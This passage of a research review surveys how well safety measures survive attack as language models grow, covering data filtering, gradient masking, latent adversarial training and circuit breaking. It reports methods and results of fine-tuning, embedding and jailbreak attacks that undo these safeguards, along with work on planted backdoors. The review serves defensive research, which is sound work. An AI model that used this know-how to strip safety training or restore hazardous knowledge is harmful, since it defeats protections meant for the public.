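Filtering more aggressively catches more hazardous documents but also removes more useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

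### Giving unwanted knowledge its own parameters

Gradient routing is a way to live with missed documents. The model learns the unwanted material, but in a part of the network that the developer later deletes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing how training assigns responsibility for errors. Ordinary training passes derivatives backwards from the loss $L$ through every intermediate quantity $v$ in the network. Gradient routing multiplies each step of that calculation by a weight $\alpha$, which can differ for each training example $z_i$:

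$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u\,\in\,\mathrm{child}(v)}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\;\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\;\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}.$$

The children of $v$ are the quantities the network computes directly from it. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks a path, so the example can't change parameters that affect the loss only through that path. The model computes its outputs as usual.

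Cloud and colleagues found that routing what a model learns from a few labelled examples also routes what it learns from related, unlabelled ones, an effect they call absorption. Without this effect, the method would work only on labelled text and have little advantage over filtering. In a 303M-parameter model, they confined what it learned from predicting the token "California" to a single entry of the activation vector in layers 6 to 18. That entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those tokens.

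To remove an ability, the method adds new neurons to some layers, then trains the model from scratch while reducing, or even reversing, the learning rate of the original neurons on chosen tokens from the forget set. The new neurons are then deleted, and brief fine-tuning on retain text repairs the damage. In a test on a 28M-parameter model trained on children's stories, the forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When only part of that set was labelled, the method beat every alternative, including filtering. The researchers also applied it to a 0.7B-parameter model.

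Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, for example one of 32 attention heads (which move information between tokens) and 64 of 2,048 neurons. Training then treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the reserved ones |
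| Labelled as safe | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rest of the network learns from the safe text to work without the reserved part, so setting that part to zero after training does little harm. The earlier method blocked derivatives inside the network, which also altered the updates to layers further back. Selective gradient masking calculates all the derivatives normally, then discards those for the parameters it protects. Shilov and colleagues found that this did less damage to retained abilities and let less unwanted knowledge through.

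### Leakage falls as models grow

To measure what gets past the masks, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They also trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This told them how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to predict Spanish as well as the masked model did after deletion. They define

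$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw}}.$$

With data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the 64M-parameter model, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (a fifth of the Spanish text) had the effect of 965,000, a leakage of 0.007. Leakage fell consistently as model size increased from 8M to 64M parameters.

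This trend is one of the few in scaling that clearly favour the developer, and it held even though the reserved part stayed the same size while the rest of the network grew. But the largest model in the series had only eight times as many parameters as the smallest. Spanish and English also have largely different vocabularies, which should make them easier to separate than, say, virology and medicine. Leakage is also measured as a rate, and the training data grew roughly in proportion to the models. If the same share of unwanted text goes unlabelled at every size, the total amount that leaks falls across the series only if the leakage rate drops by more than a factor of eight.

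The likely mechanism is that the reserved parameters become good at Spanish early on, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts them further. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each part of a trained model. Spanish text did mostly change the reserved part. But both languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts, so the size of the changes alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into it. Their direction probably matters too.

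### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a 254M-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It seems to have learned from the medical and chemical articles without picking up as much of the biology in them. Masking made general training 5 or 6% less efficient.

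They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, the unfiltered model had learned from about 137 million tokens of biology, or 3.7% of the original training text.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens | Share of the biology in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13M | 10% |
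| Weak filter | 325 | 85M | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92M | 67% |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92M | 67% |

The attacker needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model saw in pretraining. That is close to teaching the subject from scratch, whereas undoing RMU took a tenth.

Masking barely beat the weak filter in this test, and some of the masked model's resistance came from its being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues also attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the masked model's general performance. Later in fine-tuning, the masked model relearned biology at the same rate as the model with the weak filter. The reason to use masking is therefore how it handles unlabelled text rather than any extra resistance to fine-tuning.

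Relearning also took far more tokens than in the medical experiments. Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.12 million tokens to undo document filtering in a 224M model, while undoing the weak filter here took about 700 times as many. The choice of test text probably explains much of the gap. In the medical experiments, the attacker could catch up with the unfiltered model partly by learning a new style, which wasn't possible in the Wikipedia experiment because the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of article. The number of tokens needed for relearning means little unless we know what the comparison model was trained on.

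Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Their models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP and other tests of dangerous abilities. The models also had a simpler architecture than mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who has already trained a model on everything could try distillation instead. In distillation, a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher:

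$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Lee and colleagues (2025), whose work O'Brien and colleagues discuss, used this to make suppression of an ability more durable. The teacher is an unlearned model, and the student starts either from random weights or from a copy of the teacher partly overwritten with noise.

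Distillation should work if unlearning mostly adds a wrapper around abilities that remain in the weights, as Jain and colleagues found in small networks. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so training shouldn't rebuild an ability that the wrapper hides, provided the outputs don't reveal it. Adding more noise to the weights destroys more of the hidden ability but requires more retraining.

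O'Brien and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the students had at most 500M parameters and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps. Compute is likely to be the main obstacle for larger models. Training a fresh student takes something like a second pretraining run, although a partly noised one should take less. The student also inherits the teacher's mistakes. If unlearning leaves traces of the knowledge in the teacher's outputs, a large student that learns efficiently may pick them up better than a small one.

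### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues tested plain filtering on a much larger scale. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 biology documents in a WMDP forget set. Any pretraining document containing at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which checked whether it was about the dangerous topics. About 92% of documents had fewer than two terms and did not need the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

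The main experiments, though, made little use of the classifier. The strong filter skipped it and deleted every document the term list caught, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter also used the term list alone for the first 500 billion tokens, and added the classifier only for the final 50 billion, a phase with more high-quality and specialised text. The results therefore show how well a crude filter works when the developer is willing to lose a lot of harmless biology text.

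Testing what the models knew was difficult because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, nearly as many as the unfiltered model gets. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. One dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other removed the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

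The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test. On the first, they still did somewhat better than models with circuit breaking. Neither filter visibly reduced the models' abilities outside biology.

The attack made two passes over the 24,453 documents, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted it for more than ten times as long as those with circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

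Filtering pretraining data has withstood fine-tuning better than post-hoc methods at 254M, 1.8B and 6.9B parameters. The post-hoc method was RMU at the two smaller sizes and circuit breaking at the largest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, three research groups found the same ranking across a 27-fold range of sizes, which is better support than most rankings of unlearning methods have.

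It is much less clear how much protection filtering gives at larger sizes. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models at only one size and list scaling trends as future work. They also say that their attack was not very large in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost around $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. By the usual rule of thumb, it used 0.06% of the pretraining compute.

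Data will probably be a bigger obstacle than compute. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous texts may be much harder. Nobody knows how good such a collection has to be, and a larger model may well need fewer texts.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from paper abstracts and gave the models each question with its abstract, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking mostly prevented this, because it disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also improved resistance to several other attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

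This weakness could easily grow with scale. Frontier models can search the web, read long documents and combine what they find, so they depend less on memory. On the other hand, O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. How much the model adds depends on how well it can apply the paper, and filtering leaves that general ability intact.

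The same property can be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could filter a subject out of the pretraining data and then give trusted users access to a database on that subject.

O'Brien and colleagues also mixed corrupted versions of the forget documents into the last phase of training, on the theory that a model trained on false biology would be harder to teach the real facts than one that had learned none. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false texts may have made the models more familiar with biological language, which helps with guessing.

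### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies of models trained on data without toxic or harmful text, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (a different group from the makers of WMDP). After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

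O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the models of Maini and colleagues. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour also worked on them.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, doesn't require precise information. A model can learn it from a few examples or piece it together from ordinary text about people behaving badly.

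The distinction is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways that could explain their results. The toxicity studies used safety-trained models with fewer than 2B parameters, while the biology models had 6.9B parameters and no safety training. The biology experiments also measured what a model knows, while the toxicity experiments measured how it behaves. A cleaner test would be to filter one corpus for biology and for toxicity separately, train models of several sizes on each version, and attack them all in the same way.

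### What leading developers have reported

Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, filter dangerous material out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the public statements they reviewed specified what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then pretrained models from scratch. Filtering reduced above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and left useful abilities unchanged. For example, if an unfiltered model scored 60% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the filtered model would score about 48%.

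That is a much smaller effect than O'Brien and colleagues saw on the test without answer options. The difference could come from the tests or from how much each filter removed. Chen and colleagues tried to keep useful knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative case at frontier scale is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Maier (2026) describes the model's security measures in detail in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during training. It traced the rise to two sources: security content in the general data for mid-training, a stage that follows the main pretraining, and a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

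Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It also trained a version with that material left in, which allows a direct comparison that developers rarely publish. In the company's internal test, models try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts at each. The table also includes a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, with its score on the same test taken from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

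| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% | 0.5 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data included | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 to 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 to 1 |

Without the data removal, the model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This may understate the effect, because scores bunch up as they approach 100%. In log odds, which correct for this, the removal reduced the gain by 27%, so the released model kept most of the improvement by either measure.

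Moonshot AI, however, began filtering only after pretraining. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so both versions inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering lost most of its effect even when it began partway through pretraining. A model that had never read about security might have lost much more.

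Even so, the rise from 33.3% to 81.0% is difficult to explain by knowledge left over from K3, since K3 had the same knowledge and scored far lower. K3 also doesn't seem to have scored lower because it refused to try. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. It was much less able than the leading models. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

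Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from training unrelated to security. Exploiting a flaw takes many of the same abilities as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code, guessing what is wrong and testing the guess. A developer can't remove these abilities from a programming model without ruining it. The filter may also have missed some material, because ordinary code is full of bug reports and security fixes. In that case a better filter would help, but it would have to remove more of the programming data.

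The test prompt also includes the source code and a hint, which give the model much of the information it needs. In this respect, the test is more like the biology test with abstracts, which filtered models passed, than the one without them.

Hacking is therefore a skill, rather than knowledge or a propensity, and a capable model can rebuild it from other skills. More capable models could become able to rebuild some knowledge too. A 6.9B model that has never read about a laboratory technique has little chance of working it out, but a frontier model that knows the rest of biology might. Experiments on small models can't show when this becomes possible, because small models don't reason well enough to do it. This may be the most important reason to doubt that the results of O'Brien and colleagues carry over to frontier models.

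Moonshot's stated goal was also fairly modest. It wanted to avoid releasing an open model that advanced the overall frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the released version scored below DeepSeek's model, which the version with the security data would have beaten. But K3.1 Pro already scores 81% before an attacker tampers with it, so the safeguard can lower the attacker's score by at most the remaining 9.5 points.

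A relearning test could measure how much training it would take to recover those points. Moonshot is unusually well placed to run one, because it could fine-tune the released model on the security data it left out until the score reaches 90.5%, matching the version trained with that data. The test would use a model about 400 times the size of those of O'Brien and colleagues.

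## Does latent adversarial training protect larger models better?

The papers that developed latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breaking did not compare different sizes of the same model, so they can't show whether either method works better as models grow. The closest evidence comes from adversarial training on text, in models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but at every size, doubling both sides' compute helped the attacker more than the defender. It is unclear whether these trends apply to LAT, partly because there is no agreed way to set the size of its perturbations in a wider network. Neither LAT nor circuit breaking has protected an 8B model from fine-tuning.

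### Results at 7 and 8 billion parameters

Casper and colleagues tried LAT on three models: ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 26 million parameters; DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with about 435 million; and Llama-2-7B-chat. They first planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong output. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean data while an adversary perturbed either the activations or the input. (For text, the input perturbations acted on the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network.)

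For each model, the researchers looked at the best available trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. Against unfamiliar attacks on the image classifier, LAT improved these trade-offs by 68% more than input perturbations did. In the text classifier, its advantage was only 1.1%. In Llama-2, LAT removed trojans better than input perturbations with one fine-tuning dataset and worse with another, even though the trojans were the same. Model size may not explain why LAT's advantage was smaller or less consistent in the larger models, because the tasks, architectures and attacks also differed.

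Sheshadri and colleagues had clearer success with the targeted version, in which the adversary pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against six kinds of prompt-based attack. The average success rate was 19.6% for the original model and 6.0% after further training to refuse. It fell to 1.8% when that training included perturbations of both the embeddings and four deeper layers. But the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The Llama-3 tests did not include embedding perturbations alone, so we can't tell how much the deeper perturbations added.

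LAT also took far less compute than R2D2, a method that trains on adversarial text found by searching token by token. On Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT did as well as or better than R2D2 on all but one measure, while R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the network.

The results on backdoors were the most striking. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted triggers and trained them to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after training with LAT.

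LAT helped less with unlearning. The researchers fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on two examples from the forget set, for up to 20 steps. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for versions unlearned without LAT and 59.9% for versions unlearned with it. However, the LAT versions started with lower scores, which accounts for much of the difference. The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions, where the original model scored 62.5% in biology and 43.2% in computer security.

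| Method and subject | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent + LAT, biology | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 |
| RMU, computer security | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 |
| RMU + LAT, computer security | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 |

In these comparisons, relearning restored at least as many points with LAT as without it. LAT seems to have made the initial unlearning stronger, but there is little sign that it made the knowledge harder to relearn.

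Circuit breaking produced similarly large gains against prompt-based attacks. Zou and colleagues report that it also cut the average success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for a version trained on adversarial text. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. The main drawback was more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B.

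Protection was best against the kinds of harm in the training examples. Training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, carried over to other harms less well than training on a broad one. This could be a problem at frontier scale, because a more capable model can help with more kinds of harm and developers would need examples of them all.

The strongest claims about circuit breaking also depended on the attack. When Zou and colleagues directly optimised the input embeddings, an attack they considered unrealistically strong, it succeeded only 9.6% of the time against Llama and 15.7% against Mistral. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached 100%. A comparison across model sizes could also underestimate attack success if testers reuse attack settings from a smaller model.

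### Adversarial training on text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how resistance to adversarial text changes with model size in two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They turned most of the models into classifiers that judge, for example, whether an email is spam. An attack adds a short string of tokens to the text and succeeds if it changes a correct label to a wrong one. Even very small models do well on most of the classification tasks before an attack, so the study could include them. On a test of refusing harmful requests, only the Qwen models with at least 3B parameters refused more than 90% of the time before an attack.

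Size alone didn't reliably make models more robust. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The trends were even less clear in Qwen2.5. Larger Qwen models resisted attacks better on the refusal test, but they had already had safety training, so this isn't evidence about size alone.

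Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of 1,000 clean and adversarial texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and with more training it fell below 5% at every model size.

Larger models reached the same level of robustness in fewer training rounds but used more compute overall. The compute per round is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $N$, so a model that needs $r(N)$ rounds uses total compute proportional to $N\,r(N)$. A model ten times as large would use less compute only if it needed less than a tenth as many rounds, and the reduction in rounds was smaller than that. Larger models that were more robust at the start remained more robust during training, but the gap did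 not widen.

Model size had a mixed effect on robustness to unfamiliar attacks. After training on attack strings at the end of the text, larger Pythia models resisted strings inserted slightly earlier better than smaller ones did. When the strings came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. When the researchers trained on random strings and tested with a much stronger attack, small models benefited more than large ones.

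### How the offence-defence slope works

To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attack needs to reach a 2% success rate. They ran the attack for more and more iterations on each version of a model, interpolated to find where it crossed 2%, and converted the result into compute per attacked text, $A$. The defence compute $D$ includes both finding adversarial examples and training on them. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the slope $b$ of the line relating the two corresponds to

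$$A = c\,D^{\,b}.$$

If the slope $b$ is 1, doubling the defence compute $D$ doubles the compute $A$ needed for the attack. If $b$ is less than 1, the attacker gains whenever both sides double their compute. For example, when $b$ is 0.5, doubling $D$ raises the required $A$ by only 41%. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size, and even lower slopes when the attack differed from the one used in training.

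They nonetheless suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, even if the slope does not approach 1, because the lines for larger models sit higher and further to the left. In the formula, this means that $c$ grows with model size.

Some of this shift is automatic if we count compute in operations. Suppose that size has no effect on robustness, so that after $r$ rounds of training any model takes $g\,r^{\,b}$ attack iterations to break, where $g$ is a constant. The cost of both a round and an iteration is proportional to $N$, which gives

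$$A \propto N^{\,1-b}\,D^{\,b}.$$

With a slope of 0.5, attacking a model ten times as large would then seem to take 3.2 times as much compute at the same defence compute. The defender would have gained nothing, because the ratio of attack compute to defence compute after any given number of rounds would be the same for both models.

Dividing both amounts of compute by the amount used for pretraining removes this effect for Pythia, because all of its models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Howe and colleagues plot their results both ways. Attacks also needed more iterations against larger Pythia models even before adversarial training, which is separate evidence of a real benefit from size. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5, where attacks needed similar numbers of iterations at every size.

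The slope also doesn't show which side can spend enough to win. The defender spends $D$ once, while $A$ is what an attacker spends on a single text. A company that serves a model to millions of people might accept a slope below 1 if $A$ were large enough, but an attacker who needs only one harmful answer might be willing to spend that much.

### Would LAT follow the same trends?

Larger models would probably need fewer examples for LAT too, because they tend to learn more from each example on any task. The compute required could be quite different. Howe and colleagues point out that searching for adversarial text is less efficient than perturbing activations, and suggest that latent methods might change the slope in the defender's favour.

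A search that takes less compute would not be enough to improve the slope. If LAT gave the same protection for a fixed fraction of the compute, the whole line would move to the left and its slope would stay the same. This could still be valuable, because with a slope of 0.5, a defence that needed 700 times less compute would force an attacker to use about 26 times as much compute for the same defence budget. For the slope to improve, LAT's advantage would have to grow as training continues, which these experiments did not test.

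A wider network also gives an adversary more directions in which to push its activations, while the number of possible ten-token strings is the same for every model that shares a vocabulary. Casper and colleagues note that no real input can produce some of these activations. They see this as an advantage in the search for untested failures, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) makes the same case. But some of the training might also be wasted on defending against activations that never occur, and this waste could grow with width.

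LAT depends most on whether training against one kind of disturbance protects against another, because developers train on perturbed activations and hope for robustness to text. In the results on text, larger models generalised better to strings in a slightly different position but learned less from random strings that could help against a stronger attack. It is hard to say which result is the better guide to LAT.

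### How large should the perturbation be?

To compare LAT fairly at two model sizes, we need to know which perturbation limit $\epsilon$ in the larger model corresponds to a given value in the smaller one. Casper and colleagues say that even for one model, a perturbation's size is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way, so they tried a range of values.

One option is to keep the perturbation at the same length relative to the activations. If an activation vector has $d$ entries of typical size $s$, its length is about $s\sqrt{d}$, so the relative size of the perturbation is

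$$\rho=\frac{\epsilon}{s\sqrt{d}}.$$

Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries per activation vector and Llama-3-70B has 8,192. If typical entries were the same size in both, $\epsilon$ would have to be 1.41 times as large in the 70B model to keep $\rho$ constant. With the same $\epsilon$, the adversary would be relatively weaker in the larger model, which might learn less from it. RMU has the same problem when the length of its random target stays fixed as networks get wider.

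But a perturbation with the same relative length may not be equally disruptive. Suppose the model represents its decision to refuse as a signal of strength $a$ along one direction. An adversary who knows the direction can cancel the signal with a perturbation of length $a$, however long the rest of the vector is. If $a$ grows in proportion to the length of the vector, $\rho$ should stay constant. If the vector gets longer because a wider network represents more features at once, while $a$ stays the same, then $\epsilon$ should stay the same too. This simplified example assumes that a single direction controls refusal, but it shows why width alone can't determine the right $\epsilon$.

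The length of the activations can also change during training. Zou and colleagues found that activations on harmful text often became much longer after circuit breaking. A perturbation of fixed length would then be relatively smaller, which alone could make the model seem more robust. LAT with a fixed $\epsilon$ may even encourage a model to lengthen its activations, because the layers of most language models rescale their input. Limiting the perturbation to a fraction of the current length would remove this incentive.

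Casper and colleagues tried a measure that adjusts for how much each entry normally varies, and found no clear difference. They also kept perturbed activations between the lowest and highest values in the current batch, which partly adjusts for scale automatically. But they did not compare two sizes of the same language model, where an adjustment would matter most.

Depth is a further complication. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturbed four layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each. That is one layer in eight in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, but would be one in 20 in Llama-3-70B, which has 80. The larger network would therefore have more layers in which to correct or amplify each perturbation. Perturbing ten layers would restore the spacing but give the adversary ten separately limited perturbations instead of four.

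A practical alternative is to choose $\epsilon$ by its effect on the model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, perturb the embeddings of models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Their middle setting is the $\epsilon$ that gives the lowest loss on ordinary held-out data, and they also try larger values (at least double) and smaller ones (at most half). Developers could repeat this for models of any size. But the best $\epsilon$ for ordinary performance may be too small to protect the model much, so for LAT it might make more sense to use the largest $\epsilon$ that keeps the drop in general ability below a set limit, such as one point on MMLU.

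Researchers could then compare the protected models by attacking them with adversarial text or fine-tuning, neither of which depends on $\epsilon$. The attacks would have to be strong, since Tamber and colleagues found that a small attack budget can make a model look more robust than it is.

### Fine-tuning the defended models

Resistance to prompts and resistance to fine-tuning are separate questions. LAT and circuit breaking have done well against prompts but badly against fine-tuning.

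In TAMPERBENCH, Hossain and colleagues tampered with models in nine ways. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the weights, two on harmless data and six on harmful data, and the ninth perturbs the embeddings while the model runs. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and on how specific and convincing its answer is. For each attack, they took the highest score reached without the model losing more than a tenth of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, an attack could score well even if it left the model compliant but too damaged to be useful. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

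The 21 models all had worst-case scores above 0.74, and they included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the defences generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering, with two partial exceptions. One, an extension of circuit breaking, lowered scores after fine-tuning on harmless data (0.26 on average, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model) but not after deliberate attacks. The other, TAR, simulates tampering during training. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

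Perturbing the embeddings, the attack most similar to LAT's own training, raised harmfulness relatively little in models with 7B or 8B parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised it much more. Even if LAT fully prevented embedding attacks, someone with the weights could fine-tune the model instead. This is consistent with the biology result at 6.9B, where the protection from circuit breaking combined with LAT did not last nearly as long as the protection from data filtering.

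In the preliminary runs on larger models without added defences, tampering worked about as well as at 8B. The table shows the harmfulness scores.

| Model family and attack | 8B | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Llama-3-Instruct, fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |
| Qwen3, fine-tuning to respond to a jailbreak prompt | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) |

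A more capable model gives more specific and convincing answers once it complies, so the larger models' higher scores for fine-tuning on harmful data don't necessarily mean that their refusals were weaker. The researchers tried 30 attack configurations on the larger models and 40 on the smaller ones, so a more extensive search probably doesn't explain the higher scores.

No defended model was larger than 8B, but LAT and circuit breaking both failed at that size, and ordinary models were vulnerable at 70B, so neither method would be likely to withstand fine-tuning at 70B. They might still slow an attacker down more at 70B than at 8B. The scores can't show this, because they measure how harmful a model became under the best attack, not how much fine-tuning the attack took.

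A test at 70B would also need a tuned defence. At 8B, Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, the Booster defence reduced Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, scores were still at least 0.82 with both of the defences they tuned this way. Settings copied from an 8B model could therefore make a defence look worse at 70B than it is, especially against attackers with little data or compute.

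## Do behaviours added by fine-tuning last longer in larger models?

Unlearning, LAT and circuit breaking all work by fine-tuning, so they may share the weaknesses of other fine-tuned behaviour. Larger models lose fine-tuned behaviour faster when someone trains them to do the opposite. But they often remember earlier tasks better when the new training is about something else, and safety training is less effective at removing hidden backdoors from them. Most of these results would make sense if larger models need fewer examples to learn what the new data teaches and change less in other respects. None of the studies tested both parts of this explanation on the same models.

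### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning moves a language model away from its pretrained behaviour, but further fine-tuning lets it quickly revert, like a stretched spring. They call this elasticity and derive it from the link between prediction and data compression.

A model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits. With a standard method called arithmetic coding, a text $x$ takes about

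$$-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

bits, which is the ordinary training loss in other units. Training on several datasets therefore amounts to finding one code that is short for all of them together. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible texts with a probability at every branch, and assume that a larger model can capture the tree to a greater depth. In the tree for the combined data, each probability is an average weighted by the amount of data:

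$$p_{\mathcal D}=\frac{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|\,p_{\mathcal D_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|}.$$

Suppose a model is trained on pretraining data, then on a much smaller alignment dataset, and someone later fine-tunes it on an even smaller dataset. Ji and colleagues conclude that as this last dataset grows, the model's fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, and that its fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where $k$ is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. This is their spring law, which treats each dataset as a spring whose stiffness is the dataset's size.

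### What the argument really implies

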